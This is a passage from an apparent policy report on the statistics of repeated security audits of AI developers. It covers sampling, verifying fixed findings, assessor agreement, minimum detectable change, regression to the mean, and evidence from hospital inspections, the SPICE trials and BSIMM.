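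In a year with 10,000 copies, a failure rate below 5% could still mean almost 500 without approval, and one is enough for a theft. Where software records events in a standard form, the assessor should check all of them automatically. The assessor should use sampling for questions that need human judgement, such as whether the second person had a good reason to approve or whether staff properly investigated an alert.

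Showing that a failure rate has fallen takes far more records than showing that it is low. If p₁ is the rate in the first round and p₂ the rate in the second, the number needed in each round is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits the risk of reporting a change when there was none to 5%. The 0.84 gives the comparison 80% power, which is the chance of detecting the change if it is real. For a fall from 10% to 5%:

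n = 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.0475) / 0.0025 ≈ 431

The assessor needs about 430 records in each round to detect the fall. With 59 in each, the chance of detecting it would be less than one in five. About 100 records in each round would be enough to detect a larger fall, from 10% to 1%. The formula assumes two separate random samples from large lists and the same definition of failure in both.

Given these figures, an audit of ordinary size can't support many of the year-on-year claims it might make. If two-person approval is used only 200 times a year, the assessor should check all 200 records. If 20 failed last year and 10 failed this year, the company had fewer failures. That comparison has no sampling error, but it doesn't show whether the lower rate will last.

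### The return visit

On the second visit, the assessor should start with the old findings, because the company promised to fix them and they are easy to skip if time runs short. For each finding, the assessor repeats the test that the control failed. The finding counts as a verified closure only if the control now passes, regardless of the finding's status in the company's tracking system.

The next step is to retest the controls that passed last time, or a random sample of them if there are too many. A control that passed before and fails now is a lapse. Here is an invented example in which the first team rated 60 controls, passed 40 and recorded one finding on each of the other 20:

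| Result of the second visit | Number |
|---|---|
| **Old findings** | **20** |
| Verified closure, by the agreed date | 11 |
| Verified closure, late | 4 |
| The company reported it fixed, but the retest failed | 3 |
| Still open, as the company admits | 2 |
| **Controls that passed before** | **40** |
| Still pass | 36 |
| Lapses | 4 |

The company would report that it had closed 18 of 20 findings (90%), but the assessor can verify only 15 (75%). The number of controls that pass has risen from 40 to 51, a net gain of 11 from 15 repairs and 4 lapses. The report should list the lapses separately because they show that the company doesn't always maintain its controls, and a company that repaired 11 controls and lost none would have the same net gain.

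Assessors should count late closures separately because an attacker can use a weakness until the company fixes it. The repair date is in the system's change records. If a fix was due in March and the company made it the week before the December visit, an attacker had nine more months to use the weakness than the plan allowed. A company that makes most of its repairs in the fortnight before a visit is probably responding to the audit rather than the risk.

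Before recording a lapse, the assessor should look up when the control stopped working. If the settings haven't changed since before the first visit, the first team missed the problem, and the assessor should correct the baseline.

After rechecking the old findings, the assessor draws a fresh sample of records from the period since the last visit. The company has had a year to prepare for questions about the old findings, so the fresh sample is better evidence of its ordinary practice. The assessor must keep the two sets of results separate. The assessor chose the old findings because they had failed, so adding them to a random sample would distort the failure rate.

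According to Mason and Salmon, defence assessors reassess a requirement after the contractor completes its plan to meet it, and only then issue a new score. But the department also treats a contractor as compliant if it merely has a plan with an expected completion date. A count of compliant contractors would therefore include some with known gaps, which is one more reason to follow the scores instead.

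### Fixing the example and not the cause

A developer can close every finding and remain almost as exposed as before. Suppose 200 of the 2,000 accounts on its research systems belong to people who have left. The assessor samples 60 accounts and finds 6 of these. The developer deletes the 6, the assessor confirms the deletions, and the report shows 100% closure. But 194 of the remaining 1,994 accounts still belong to former staff, so the failure rate has dropped only from 10% to 9.7%. The developer also hasn't fixed the cause, which may be that nobody tells the IT department when a contractor leaves.

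If a finding lists six account names, someone may delete only those six accounts, even without acting in bad faith. The assessor can prevent this by writing the finding about the process, giving the six accounts as examples, and asking the company to explain why they were left open. On the return visit, the assessor checks the six and then draws a sample of 60 other accounts. With 194 still open, the new sample will almost certainly include at least one of them.

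Companies can also improve the count of closed findings by splitting one finding into several and closing the easy ones. A finding about weak logins on ten systems might become ten findings, nine of them on systems that hold nothing valuable. To guard against this, the assessor should keep the list of findings unchanged once the first report is final and use the same numbering in the second. The second report should also give closures separately for serious and minor findings.

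Some companies close a finding by deciding to accept the risk. That can be reasonable, for instance if the system will shut down in a month, but the weakness remains. Auditors should therefore count accepted risks separately from closed findings.

### Announced and unannounced visits

A company that knows the date of a visit can prepare for it. Some preparation is harmless, such as finding the right documents. But that week, staff may also follow rules they ignore for the rest of the year, so the assessor would see a company that is more careful than usual.

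Hospital inspections provide some evidence of how much observation alone can change behaviour. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, sends inspectors unannounced every 18 to 36 months. Each inspection lasts a week, and AcademyHealth notes that employees know it is happening. Barnett, Olenski and Jena (2017) compared patients admitted during inspection weeks with those admitted in the three weeks before and after, at 1,984 hospitals between 2008 and 2012. Healthcare Dive reports that 7.03% of patients admitted in inspection weeks died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% in the other weeks. In major teaching hospitals, the rate was 5.93% in inspection weeks and 6.41% in the others. Adjusting for differences between patients reduced that gap to 0.38 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.74).

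The hospitals admitted about as many patients in inspection weeks as in other weeks, so turning people away doesn't seem to explain the result. Miller writes in *Under Scrutiny* that the effect also doesn't appear to come from the things inspectors concentrate on, such as infections. The researchers suggested that staff were generally more vigilant because someone was watching. The interval for teaching hospitals comes close to zero, so the true effect may be small.

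Since these inspections were unannounced, the study doesn't show what effect advance notice has. It does show that behaviour can change as soon as inspectors arrive, so a surprise security audit isn't guaranteed to capture an ordinary week. In response to the study, the Joint Commission urged hospitals to treat every week like survey week, Becker's Hospital Review reported. Auditors can't rely on companies to do that, but they can examine records from weeks when no auditors were present.

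If a developer gets 30 days' notice, most of the sample should come from before the notice arrived. A smaller sample from the following 30 days shows whether behaviour changed. For example, 4% of copies might lack a second approval before the notice and 1% after it. The auditor should compare the 4% with the pre-notice figure from the next round, because post-notice figures would understate the problem in both years and would distort the trend if the company got better at preparing for visits.

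Surprise visits remain useful for observing behavior that leaves no record, such as whether guards check badges or people hold secure doors open for each other. Mitch and colleagues report that American regulators use unannounced, random audits to enforce health privacy rules. An AI developer can't admit people it hasn't vetted, but it could vet the auditors in advance and agree on the month of the visit without being told the day or which controls they will test.

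During an unannounced visit, the one person who can produce a log may be on holiday, and the control is then marked "not shown" for reasons unrelated to security. Switching from announced to unannounced visits can also lower a score even if security has not changed. An auditor who wants to switch could instead keep the announced visit for the yearly comparison, add a few surprise checks, and report their results separately.

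### What assessors miss

Even a careful visit can miss weaknesses, and the number of findings depends partly on who inspects. One of the few measurements of this comes from the payment card industry, where online shops that take cards must pass regular remote scans. *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry* (Rahaman, Wang and Yao, 2020) tested six commercial scanning services. This is the scanner research that Mitch and colleagues cited.

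The researchers built a shop website with 35 deliberate weaknesses, 29 of which a remote scanner should have been able to find. They ordered scans like ordinary customers, made only the repairs that each service required for a certificate, and counted what was left:

| Service | Weaknesses found, out of 29 | Weaknesses left on the certified site |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner 2 | 21 | 7 |
| Scanners 1 and 4, which share a system | 17 | 18 |
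| Scanner 5 | 16 | 15 |
| Scanner 6 | 16 | 20 |
| Scanner 3 | 7 | 25 |

A shop that switched from scanner 3 to scanner 2 could have its findings triple with no change to its website, and one that switched the other way would seem to have improved greatly.

Price and effort were poor guides to a scanner's quality. Scanners 1 and 4 used the same scanning system, but scanner 1 listed at $2,995 a year and scanner 4 at $495. Their shared system sent the website about 147,000 requests and found 17 weaknesses, while scanner 2 sent 64,000 and found 21. So an auditor's hours or fees are a poor measure of how much the auditor would catch.

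Some of the failures were errors of judgement. All six services noticed that anyone on the internet could reach the shop's database. The industry's guidelines treat this as an automatic failure, but only two services required a repair. Scanner 2 also reported a weakness that didn't exist, and the researchers had to change working code to get their certificate. A company in that position would record a verified closure without becoming any safer.

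Rahaman and colleagues also checked 1,203 real shopping sites with a less intrusive tool of their own, and found that 86% had at least one weakness that should have disqualified them from certification. They assumed that most of these sites had passed a scan, since banks require it, but couldn't confirm this for each one. They didn't study on-site audits. Human assessors can ask questions and follow up on odd answers, which a remote scanner can't do, but they may still miss weaknesses.

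A third party could plant harmless weaknesses in an isolated copy of a developer's systems and see how many the audit team finds. Suppose one year's team finds 60% of the planted weaknesses and 12 real ones, and the next year's team finds 75% and 15. Dividing each count of real weaknesses by that team's detection rate gives an estimated 20 in both years, so the increase from 12 to 15 came from better auditing. The estimate is rough because planted weaknesses may be easier or harder to find than real ones.

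An assessor who finds no failures in 59 records can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below 5%, provided they recognise every failure in the records. If they recognise only half, they can be 95% confident only that the rate is below 10%. Disagreement about how to rate the same evidence adds another error, which the assessor has to measure separately.

### The security risk of the visit itself

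Developers can reasonably object to site visits, because every visitor who can see how the weights are protected is another person an attacker could bribe, deceive or rob. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) lists seven kinds of risk from outside access to AI models, including theft of the model, accidental exposure, stolen credentials, and access that continues after the work is over. The list comes from workshops and consultations with 39 experts, and Google supported the project. It concerns people who evaluate models, but several of the risks also apply to security auditors.

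How serious these risks are depends on what the auditors hold. Auditors can check who can read the weights without having a copy of them. In the three examples above, the developer's employees can operate the systems while the auditors watch, and the files the employees try to open or send are harmless. Auditors working this way need no passwords of their own, and stealing an auditor's laptop wouldn't get anyone closer to the weights.

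Hurel and colleagues recommend established principles such as giving people the least access their work requires, for a limited time. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material on site to only part of the audit team, under a strict confidentiality agreement. For example, one vetted auditor could examine the network diagram of the building that holds the weights and tell the rest of the team only whether each control passed. The others couldn't check that auditor's judgement, so two people should see the material where possible.

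The objection is stronger for the auditors' notes. An attacker could use a list of open findings to decide where to start, but the next team needs that list to retest them. It is probably safest to keep the detailed evidence in a locked archive on the developer's premises, under a tamper-evident seal, and let the auditors take away only ratings and reference numbers. The developer must not be able to alter the archive, or the baseline would be worthless.

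Refusing visits would avoid these risks, but the company would then have only its own assessment of its controls. The defence contractor that gave itself a score of 104 got −142 from its consultant, and an error of that size seems more dangerous than a few supervised visitors. If auditors need their own user accounts, these should expire on the last day of the visit, and the next team should check that they did.

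## Telling real change from measurement error

Even when an auditor repeats last year's checks exactly, another competent auditor might rate the same evidence differently. Suppose a developer's average rating rises from 2.00 to 2.35 on a scale of 0 to 4. If the ratings of two teams visiting in the same week could easily differ by that much, the rise is weak evidence that security has improved. An auditor therefore needs to know how closely assessors agree before comparing rounds.

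### Agreement beyond chance

The share of ratings on which two assessors agree is easy to calculate, but part of it is luck. Two assessors who each pass 90% of controls at random, without looking at any evidence, will agree on about 82% of them. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the share of ratings on which the assessors agree. Pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance if each gave as many 0s, 1s and so on as they actually did, but at random. Kappa is 1 when they always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as they would by chance.

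Huang, Halak and Kang (2026), in *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework*, published enough data to work through a real case. Two assessors scored 15 security controls on each of two open-source programs for running AI models, KServe and vLLM. Both assessors used the same frozen copy of each project, the same list of permitted files and a scale from 0 to 3. Their 30 pairs of scores fall into this table, with agreements in bold:

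| | B gave 0 | B gave 1 | B gave 2 | B gave 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A gave 0 | **9** | 3 | 1 | 0 | 13 |
| A gave 1 | 3 | **2** | 2 | 0 | 7 |
| A gave 2 | 0 | 2 | **6** | 1 | 9 |
| A gave 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **1** | 1 |
| Total | 12 | 7 | 9 | 2 | 30 |

The assessors agreed on 18 of the 30, so Pₒ is 0.60. Multiplying the matching totals gives the agreement that chance would produce:

Pₑ = (13 × 12 + 7 × 7 + 9 × 9 + 1 × 2) / 30² = 0.32

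κ = (0.60 − 0.32) / (1 − 0.32) = 0.41

This version of kappa penalizes a disagreement between 0 and 1 as much as one between 0 and 3. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses, and all but one of the 12 disagreements here were by a single level. The same scores produce a kappa of 0.58 if the penalty grows in proportion to the distance between the two ratings, and 0.73 if it grows with the square of that distance. An audit report that quotes a kappa therefore has to name the version used, because otherwise a change of formula could look like better agreement.

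### The SPICE trials

Most of the evidence on how well assessors agree about maturity comes from software engineering in the 1990s. The SPICE project (Software Process Improvement and Capability Determination) drafted an international standard for rating how organisations develop software, later numbered ISO/IEC 15504, and tested the drafts at real companies. In the trials that studied agreement, assessors attended the same interviews and read the same documents, then rated the same processes separately before discussing them.

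*Assessor Agreement in Rating SPICE Processes*, by El Emam, Briand and Smith, describes a 1996 study at a British aircraft manufacturer. Pairs of assessors, one from the company and one from outside, rated 15 processes, such as peer review and software testing, on a four-point scale from "not adequate" to "fully adequate". The pairs agreed perfectly on four processes. Nine of the 15, including those four, passed a test of whether kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, exceeded 0.4.

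In one of the failures, the pair had agreed on 94% of the ratings, but the ratings were so concentrated in one category that chance would have produced a lot of agreement. An audit of a company that passes almost every control could have the same problem, so the full table of ratings is worth publishing along with kappa.

In three of the other failures, one assessor was consistently harsher. On one process, a senior manager gave his own company much lower ratings than the outsider did. On the other two, the outsider was harsher, and an assessor from the company defended his higher ratings on one of them by saying he knew things the interviewees hadn't mentioned. Replacing an insider with an outsider between rounds could therefore raise or lower a score.

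Agreement was better at the French drug company Sanofi. *The Reliability of ISO/IEC PDTR 15504 Assessments* (Simon, El Emam and colleagues, 1997) reports on two external assessors who rated 40 process instances there (a process instance is a process as one project or department carries it out). Weighted kappa ranged from 0.60 to 0.86 on the five attributes they rated, and was 0.70 for the resulting maturity levels. However, the same two people did all the rating, so another pair might have agreed less. They also didn't look beyond level 3. *Evaluating the interrater agreement of process capability rating* (1997) also found generally high agreement, except on one practice.

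El Emam (1998), in *Benchmarking Kappa for Software Process Assessment Reliability Studies*, pooled four of the studies, covering 70 process instances from 19 projects at seven European organisations. The median kappa was 0.62. A quarter of the values were below 0.44 and a quarter were above 0.78. El Emam suggested calling anything below 0.45 poor and aiming for at least 0.63. These cut-offs only compare an assessment with the others in the trials, so they don't establish that 0.63 is good enough for any particular decision, such as judging whether a developer's security has improved.

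The pooled figures may overstate the agreement to expect between repeated audits, because the assessors in the trials had seen the same evidence. Two audit teams working a year apart will interview different people and open different files. The trials did not use separate interviews, partly because of the cost and partly because interviewees might learn from the first interview what to say in the second. El Emam also left out one case with an extremely biased assessor. But the ratings came from individuals, and he assumed that teams of two or three would be more consistent.

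### Newer studies of security ratings

Few newer studies have measured agreement on security ratings, and apparently none covers a frontier AI developer. The largest is Saha and Shukla's *AI-Assisted Cybersecurity Policy Assessment* (2026). Two security researchers read two organisations' written policies and rated each of 1,007 controls from NIST's catalogue as fully, partly or not covered. Kappa was 0.76 for one organisation and 0.71 for the other. Most disagreements were about whether coverage was full or partial, for instance when a policy required a review but gave no frequency.

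Those figures are high by the standards of the SPICE trials, but the researchers rated only documents and didn't have to decide whether anyone followed the policies. The disputes in the study by Huang and colleagues centered on that question. A project's documents might describe scanning the code for vulnerabilities without any sign that the software enforced it. For this control on KServe, one assessor gave 0 and the other gave 2.

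Such disputes can shift scores as much as a real improvement does. The first assessor's scores for KServe average 1.07 and the second's average 1.27, a difference of 0.20 for the same unchanged project. Huang and colleagues later added a list of software components and an automatic security scan to copies of the two projects, which raised vLLM's average by 0.20. Someone who saw only the averages couldn't tell whether a project had added two safeguards or been scored by a different assessor.

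Assessors can also reach the same average while disagreeing on individual controls. Both assessors gave vLLM an average of 0.80, although they differed on four of its 15 controls. Huang and colleagues consider the disagreements unlikely to have much effect on their final results, because nearly all were by a single level. That may be true of the ratings they calculate for each attack, but one-level disagreements matter more in an audit that reports small changes in an average.

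An AI model that rates controls is also an assessor. Saha and Shukla tested eight language models, all since superseded, on the same policies. For one organisation, the models matched the researchers' agreed ratings between 35% and 91% of the time. An auditor who upgrades the model between rounds should therefore re-rate the old documents with the new model before comparing scores.

Other recent work describes disagreement between assessors without measuring it. *The Need for Standardized Evidence Sampling in CMMC Assessments* (Therrien, 2026) surveyed people who assess US defence contractors. Respondents frequently reported inconsistencies between assessments and wanted common guidance on choosing evidence, though they generally opposed fixed sampling percentages. *Maturity²* (2026) reviews scales for rating how easily an organisation can replace its encryption methods. One scale requires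 "adequate resources" without defining "adequate" or specifying what evidence would show it, so two assessors could reasonably disagree.

Detailed rules seem to reduce inconsistency between assessors, but they don't eliminate it. *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (2019) draws on interviews about schemes including Common Criteria, an international system in which private laboratories certify the security of products. Interviewees acknowledged visible differences between American and European practice under Common Criteria, despite long efforts at consistency. They were much more positive about consistency under DO-178C, a standard for aviation software.

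### The smallest change that counts

El Emam and Goldenson (1998), in *SPICE*, explain why an organisation that tracks its own progress needs to know the size of the error. Its scores may be higher at the second assessment than at the first, but without an estimate of the error, nobody can be confident that the difference isn't chance. They treat an observed score X as the sum of a true score T and a random error E:

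X = T + E

An organisation's true score is the average it would get if many teams assessed it under the same conditions. Measurement error is as likely to raise a score as to lower it, unlike the overstatement in a self-assessment, which raises it.

Reliability, r, is the share of the variance in observed scores that comes from real differences between organisations. The rest, 1 − r, comes from error. If SD is the standard deviation of scores across organisations, the variance of the error is SD² × (1 − r), and its square root is the standard error of one score:

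standard error = SD × √(1 − r)

A difference between two rounds contains two errors. If they are independent, their variances add up, so the standard error of the difference is √2 times as large. When nothing has changed, 95% of differences will be within 1.96 of these standard errors of zero:

smallest change that counts = 1.96 × √2 × SD × √(1 − r)

Statisticians call this the minimum detectable change. For the developer whose average rose by 0.35, assume that scores across developers have an SD of 0.5:

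| Reliability | Standard error of one score | Standard error of a difference | Smallest change that counts | Does a rise of 0.35 count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.62 | No |
| 0.90 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.44 | No |
| 0.95 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.31 | Yes |

El Emam and Goldenson regarded a reliability of at least 0.8, and preferably 0.9 or more, as good. Neither threshold is high enough here, because the rise of 0.35 can be distinguished from measurement error only if reliability is at least about 0.94.

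A rise within the margin of error may still be real. At a reliability of 0.80, the 95% range for the true change runs from −0.27 to 0.97, so the developer's practices may have become slightly worse or much better. An audit this noisy would miss a true rise of 0.35 about four times out of five. The fair verdict is therefore "no detectable change" rather than "no change".

Small gains can also add up. If the average rises by another 0.35 in the third round, the total gain of 0.70 exceeds the threshold of 0.62, although neither yearly gain did. The threshold is the same for any two rounds, so comparing the first and last is most likely to show slow progress.

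Kappa can't replace r in the formula because it describes agreement on individual ratings, while r applies to an organisation's whole score, in which some of the errors on individual controls cancel out. To estimate r, two teams would have to score the same group of developers at about the same time. Repeating the assessment a year later wouldn't work, as El Emam and Goldenson point out, because a real improvement would look like unreliability. A repeat could also make the scores look more reliable than they are if staff had learned the right answers or assessors repeated their old ratings to seem consistent. Nobody has published an estimate of r for audits of AI developers, so the values in the table are assumptions.

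If the same assessor does both audits, the formula may set the threshold too high, because any constant bias cancels out of the difference, as it does in repeated self-assessments. For example, at a reliability of 0.80, the threshold falls from 0.62 to 0.44 if the errors in the two rounds have a correlation of 0.5.

If a new assessor is consistently more lenient than the old one, the change in score can exceed the threshold even when security practices haven't improved. The formula doesn't account for this because it covers only random error.

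### Regression to the mean

The developers with the lowest scores in the first round will probably score higher in the second, even if they fix nothing. A very low score usually reflects both weak security and some bad luck, such as a strict assessor or a log that nobody could find that week. Without fixes, the security will still be weak a year later, but the same bad luck probably won't recur.

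Suppose developers average 2.0 with a reliability of 0.80, and one of them scores 1.2. With no real change, its expected score in the next round is:

2.0 + 0.80 × (1.2 − 2.0) = 1.36

The developer's score would rise by 0.16 on average even if its practices stayed the same. If it scores 1.70 the next time, it has gained 0.50, but only 0.34 of that is beyond the gain expected from regression to the mean. Similarly, a developer that scored 2.8 would be expected to score 2.64 the next time. At a reliability of 0.95, the expected shift in each direction shrinks to 0.04.

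Regression to the mean can make any programme that starts with the worst performers look more effective than it is. If a regulator orders the three lowest-scoring developers to hire consultants, their average score will probably rise whether or not the consultants help. Comparing them with developers that had similar scores and received no order would reveal this, but a regulator overseeing six or eight companies is unlikely to have such a group. A more practical solution is to have a second team score the selected developers again before the consultants start, and use that score as the baseline. The regulator didn't choose the developers based on the second team's score, so bad luck is no more likely than good luck to have affected it.

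The same thing can happen inside one company. El Emam and Goldenson describe an organisation that is tempted to pour resources into its lowest-scoring process, although that score may be low partly by chance. If it is, the next score would probably rise partly by chance too, and managers might credit the new spending with the whole improvement.

The calculation depends on choosing the right average. A small laboratory with no security staff may score 1.2 because such laboratories usually score about that. If similar laboratories average 1.3, the score should drift towards 1.3 rather than 2.0, and the expected gain is only 0.02.

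### Comparing control by control

An average combines improvements and lapses in one number. Where both rounds tested the same controls and gave each a pass or a fail, the auditor can count them separately. In this invented example, there are 100 controls:

| | Passed in round 2 | Failed in round 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Passed in round 1** | 55 | 7 | 62 |
| **Failed in round 1** | 18 | 20 | 38 |
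| **Total** | 73 | 27 | 100 |

The number of passes has risen from 62 to 73, a net gain of 11 that hides seven lapses.

McNemar's test, a standard method for paired yes-or-no results, shows whether 18 against 7 is more lopsided than chance would usually produce. The 75 controls with the same result in both rounds drop out. If only random rating errors were at work, each of the other 25 would be as likely to have moved up as down, like the toss of a coin. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 18 to 7, in either direction, is:

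p = 2 × P(7 or fewer heads in 25 tosses) ≈ 0.04

By the usual 5% standard, the improvement is statistically significant, though only just.

That result relies on the 25 changes being independent, and changes in security controls often aren't. Suppose 12 of the 18 new passes depend on one new login system. A single decision by the company produced all 12, but a single mistake by the assessor about that system could have done so too. If the 12 count as one change, there are 7 improvements against 7 lapses, and p rises to 1. All 12 controls may be better, but the test no longer supports the claim that the company is improving overall. The auditor should group controls that share a system for the test, and should do so before seeing the results.

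The test also can't distinguish real improvement from a more lenient assessor. El Emam and colleagues used essentially the same calculation, a sign test, to identify the consistently harsher assessors at the aircraft manufacturer. A significant result therefore means only that the ratings moved mostly in one direction, which a change of assessor can cause.

Rating errors can also look like lapses. If the pass mark in the study by Huang and colleagues had been a score of 2, 5 of the 30 results would have switched between pass and fail depending on the assessor. At that rate, about 17 of 100 controls would switch between audits even if nothing had changed, so all seven lapses in the example could be errors. Controls with clearer tests should switch less often.

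### A handful of developers and a few rounds

Statistical tests work best with many observations, but there are few frontier AI developers. If five developers all score higher in the second round, the same coin-tossing calculation gives p = 0.06, which is above the usual 5% threshold. Six out of six would give 0.03, but the results aren't fully independent if one audit firm assessed every developer.

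Accumulating audit rounds will also take years. Illinois's yearly audits start in 2028, so a third round is unlikely before 2030. Three scores in a row can easily look like a trend. If a developer's true score never changes, its three observed scores will still come out in rising order one time in six. Among five such developers, the chance that at least one appears to improve steadily is about 60%.

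With so few developers, even the size of the error is uncertain. Suppose two teams score each of five developers in the same month, and the gaps between their scores give an estimated standard error of 0.16 for a difference, as in the last row of the earlier table. Because five pairs give only a rough estimate, the multiplier should be about 2.6 instead of 1.96. This raises the smallest change that counts from 0.31 to 0.41, so the gain of 0.35 no longer counts.

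Most of these problems affect averages and rankings. But even one developer has dozens or hundreds of controls, so for the next few years auditors will probably learn more from comparing those controls than from comparing companies' overall scores.

### Measuring and reducing the error

An auditor can measure agreement in every round by having two assessors rate a random sample of the controls. As in the SPICE trials, they should rate the same evidence separately before they discuss it and settle on a final rating. The sample must be large enough to estimate agreement precisely. With only 30 pairs of scores, the kappa of 0.41 in the study by Huang and colleagues has a 95% range of roughly 0.15 to 0.67, and halving its width would take about 120 pairs.

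Averaging the scores of several independent teams reduces measurement error, but slowly. With two teams in each round, the threshold of 0.62 would fall to 0.44, and getting it below 0.35 would take four. At $1 million or more for each AAL-2 audit, this is an expensive way to detect a small change. Clearer rating rules would probably reduce the error more, at a lower cost.

*Beyond the Mandate* (2026) reports on eight people who rated the severity of threats to a payment system for AI agents. After practising on two examples, they answered narrow questions about each threat, and the researchers calculated a severity band from their answers. Pairs of raters ended up with the same band 92% of the time. That figure isn't corrected for chance, and rating the severity of a threat differs from rating the maturity of a control. But an audit could borrow the method by having assessors only mark statements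 true or false, and using a formula to calculate the maturity level.

An auditor can check whether a new team is more lenient by having it rate the previous round's evidence without seeing the old ratings. Suppose the first team's ratings averaged 2.00 and the new team's ratings of the same evidence average 2.20. If the new team then gives this year's evidence an average of 2.35, the apparent rise is 0.35, but 0.20 of that comes from the change of team, which leaves a rise of 0.15.

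Ideally, the new team wouldn't know which evidence was old, but software versions and staff names will often reveal the year. A team that wants to show progress might then rate the old evidence lower. The new team also can't ask follow-up questions about a system that no longer exists. Even so, re-rating old evidence is probably the most useful of these checks, because a change in leniency can look like real change under both the threshold formula and McNemar's test. Re-rating works only if the first team kept its evidence in a form that another team can understand.

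Keeping one assessor from the previous round helps distinguish real change from measurement error. To limit the influence of the old ratings, the returning assessor should explain the evidence when asked, rate controls separately, and see the old ratings only after the new ones are final.

The published result should show the remaining error as a range. For the developer in the example, the report would print −0.27 to 0.97 beside the rise of 0.35. Readers could then see that the audit doesn't establish the direction of change, which they couldn't tell from "up from 2.00 to 2.35" alone. If a re-rating of old evidence found that the new team was more lenient, the report should correct the 0.35 for this before adding the range, since the range covers only random error.

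### When the assessor saw it happen

An assessor might reply that none of this is necessary, because they tested the control directly in both audits. Last year a single account could copy the model weights, and this year the software blocks copying until a second person approves. Calculating standard errors would not make the assessor any more certain of that change.

When a specific control has a clear test, there is little measurement error, because the assessor isn't estimating a hidden quantity from noisy ratings. The disagreements in the study by Huang and colleagues fit this pattern to some extent. Both assessors gave both projects a 0 for a published list of software components, which is a file that either exists or doesn't. They disagreed about vulnerability scanning, where they had to decide how much credit to give a description in a document. The SPICE ratings also depended heavily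 on judgement, since no clear test separates "largely adequate" from "partially adequate".

The reply is most convincing for large, visible changes. If a developer moves its weights to an isolated network and the assessor confirms that no copies remain elsewhere, that is better evidence of progress than a 0.35 rise in an average. It would be a mistake to dismiss it because the average stayed within its margin of error.

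A test on the day of the auditors' visit can't show that a security control worked all year. It can show a change since the first audit only if the first team ran the same test on the same systems.

The assessor also cannot generalise from the new control to the whole company. Developers naturally want to show visitors the controls they have just installed, not the ones that have stopped working. An assessor could correctly confirm that 18 new safeguards work and still not learn about the seven lapses.

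## What repeated assessments have shown in other sectors

Two long-running American programmes have scored many of the same organisations more than once. In one, companies volunteer to have consultants assess how they build secure software, and nearly all that return for another assessment score higher. In the other, federal agencies must have their information security rated every year, and the number of large agencies that pass has barely changed. Security may have improved more at the companies, but those that volunteer for a second assessment may also be unusually keen to improve, and the two scales respond differently to the same improvement.

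### BSIMM and software companies

The Building Security In Maturity Model (BSIMM) lists activities companies use to make their software secure, such as training developers or reviewing code with automated tools. A company gets one point for each activity the assessors find. The model started with nine companies in 2008. Synopsys' *BSIMM Foundations Report* (2022), the thirteenth edition, covered 130 companies and 125 activities.

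*Infiltrating Security into Development*, by Weir, Migues and colleagues, describes an assessment in which assessors interview about 20 people in person, including the head of the company's software security group, some of its members and employees who have to follow its rules. This takes about a month of one consultant's time. The assessors then record which activities the company carries out. They ask about practice as well as policy, but interviews are weak evidence of operating effectiveness. Two companies could get the same point for automated code review even if one fixes what the tool finds and the other mostly ignores it.

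The results for companies that came back are strikingly positive:

| Edition and comparison | Companies | Average interval | Companies whose score rose | Average rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8th edition, companies measured at least twice | 36 | | 29 | 10.3 points (33.4%) |
| 13th edition, first to second assessment | 54 | 32.6 months | 48 | 12.5 points (36.7%) |
| 13th edition, first to third assessment | 19 | 56.9 months | 18 | 20.1 points (60.4%) |

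The figures for the eighth edition come from TechBeacon's *Software security measuring stick takes it all*. Of the 54 companies in the second row, 48 scored higher the second time, four scored lower and two scored the same. If random rating errors were the only cause, a split this uneven would occur less than once in a billion tries.

Regression to the mean doesn't explain the rise either. The 54 returning companies gained 12.5 points, or 36.7%, so they started at about 34. The average for all companies was 33.9 in the seventh edition and 33.1 in the eighth, so they don't seem to have started unusually low.

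The commercial interest behind these figures is a reason for some caution. Synopsys was the model's publisher in 2022, and two of the four people who wrote *Infiltrating Security into Development* worked there. Black Duck, the current publisher, markets BSIMM assessments to companies as a way to show executives and boards that their security efforts are making a difference, a claim that is easier to make if scores go up.

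### How much of the rise came from the list

BSIMM's list of activities changes over time. Black Duck (2026) says the sixteenth edition, which covers 111 organisations, was the first to leave the model's structure unchanged. Any earlier comparison between rounds may therefore show a company improving only because activities were added to the list after its first assessment.

Synopsys published enough detail to estimate the size of this effect. Its report shows how many of the 54 companies carried out each activity in each round. Adding up the changes gives a net rise of 676 points, or 12.5 per company. BSIMM added 13 of the 125 activities in the seventh edition or later, and these account for 41 of the points. Without them, the average rise would have been 11.8. The calculation doesn't cover activities that BSIMM added earlier or has since removed, but recent additions explain very little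 of the rise.

BSIMM's levels are a more misleading measure of progress than its points. The model sorts activities into three levels by how common they are, and moves an activity when its relative frequency changes. Using metrics to decide on security budgets started at level 1 and is now at level 3, because other activities in the same group spread faster. A company that had used metrics this way since 2008 would seem to have progressed from a basic activity to an advanced one without changing anything. Counting activities avoids this problem because each is worth one point at any level.

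The counts for individual activities show what kind of change the companies made:

| Activity | Companies in round 1, out of 54 | Companies in round 2, out of 54 |
|---|---|---|
| Security champions in engineering teams | 20 | 42 |
| Cloud security controls | 3 | 21 |
| A security policy | 25 | 43 |
| A published process for software security | 29 | 46 |
| Automated code review | 34 | 48 |
| Rewards for outsiders who report weaknesses | 3 | 13 |
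| Security requirements that drive testing | 43 | 39 |
| Sending defects found in live software back to developers | 45 | 39 |

Strategy, compliance and standards make up 27% of the activities assessed but 43% of the rise between assessments. Code review, security testing and penetration testing (simulated break-ins) make up 22% of the activities and 17% of the rise. Synopsys suggests that companies concentrate on technical work before their first assessment and turn to governance afterwards. Policies and processes may also be quicker to add than technical safeguards. AI developers could improve in the same uneven way between audits, and a total score would not show it.

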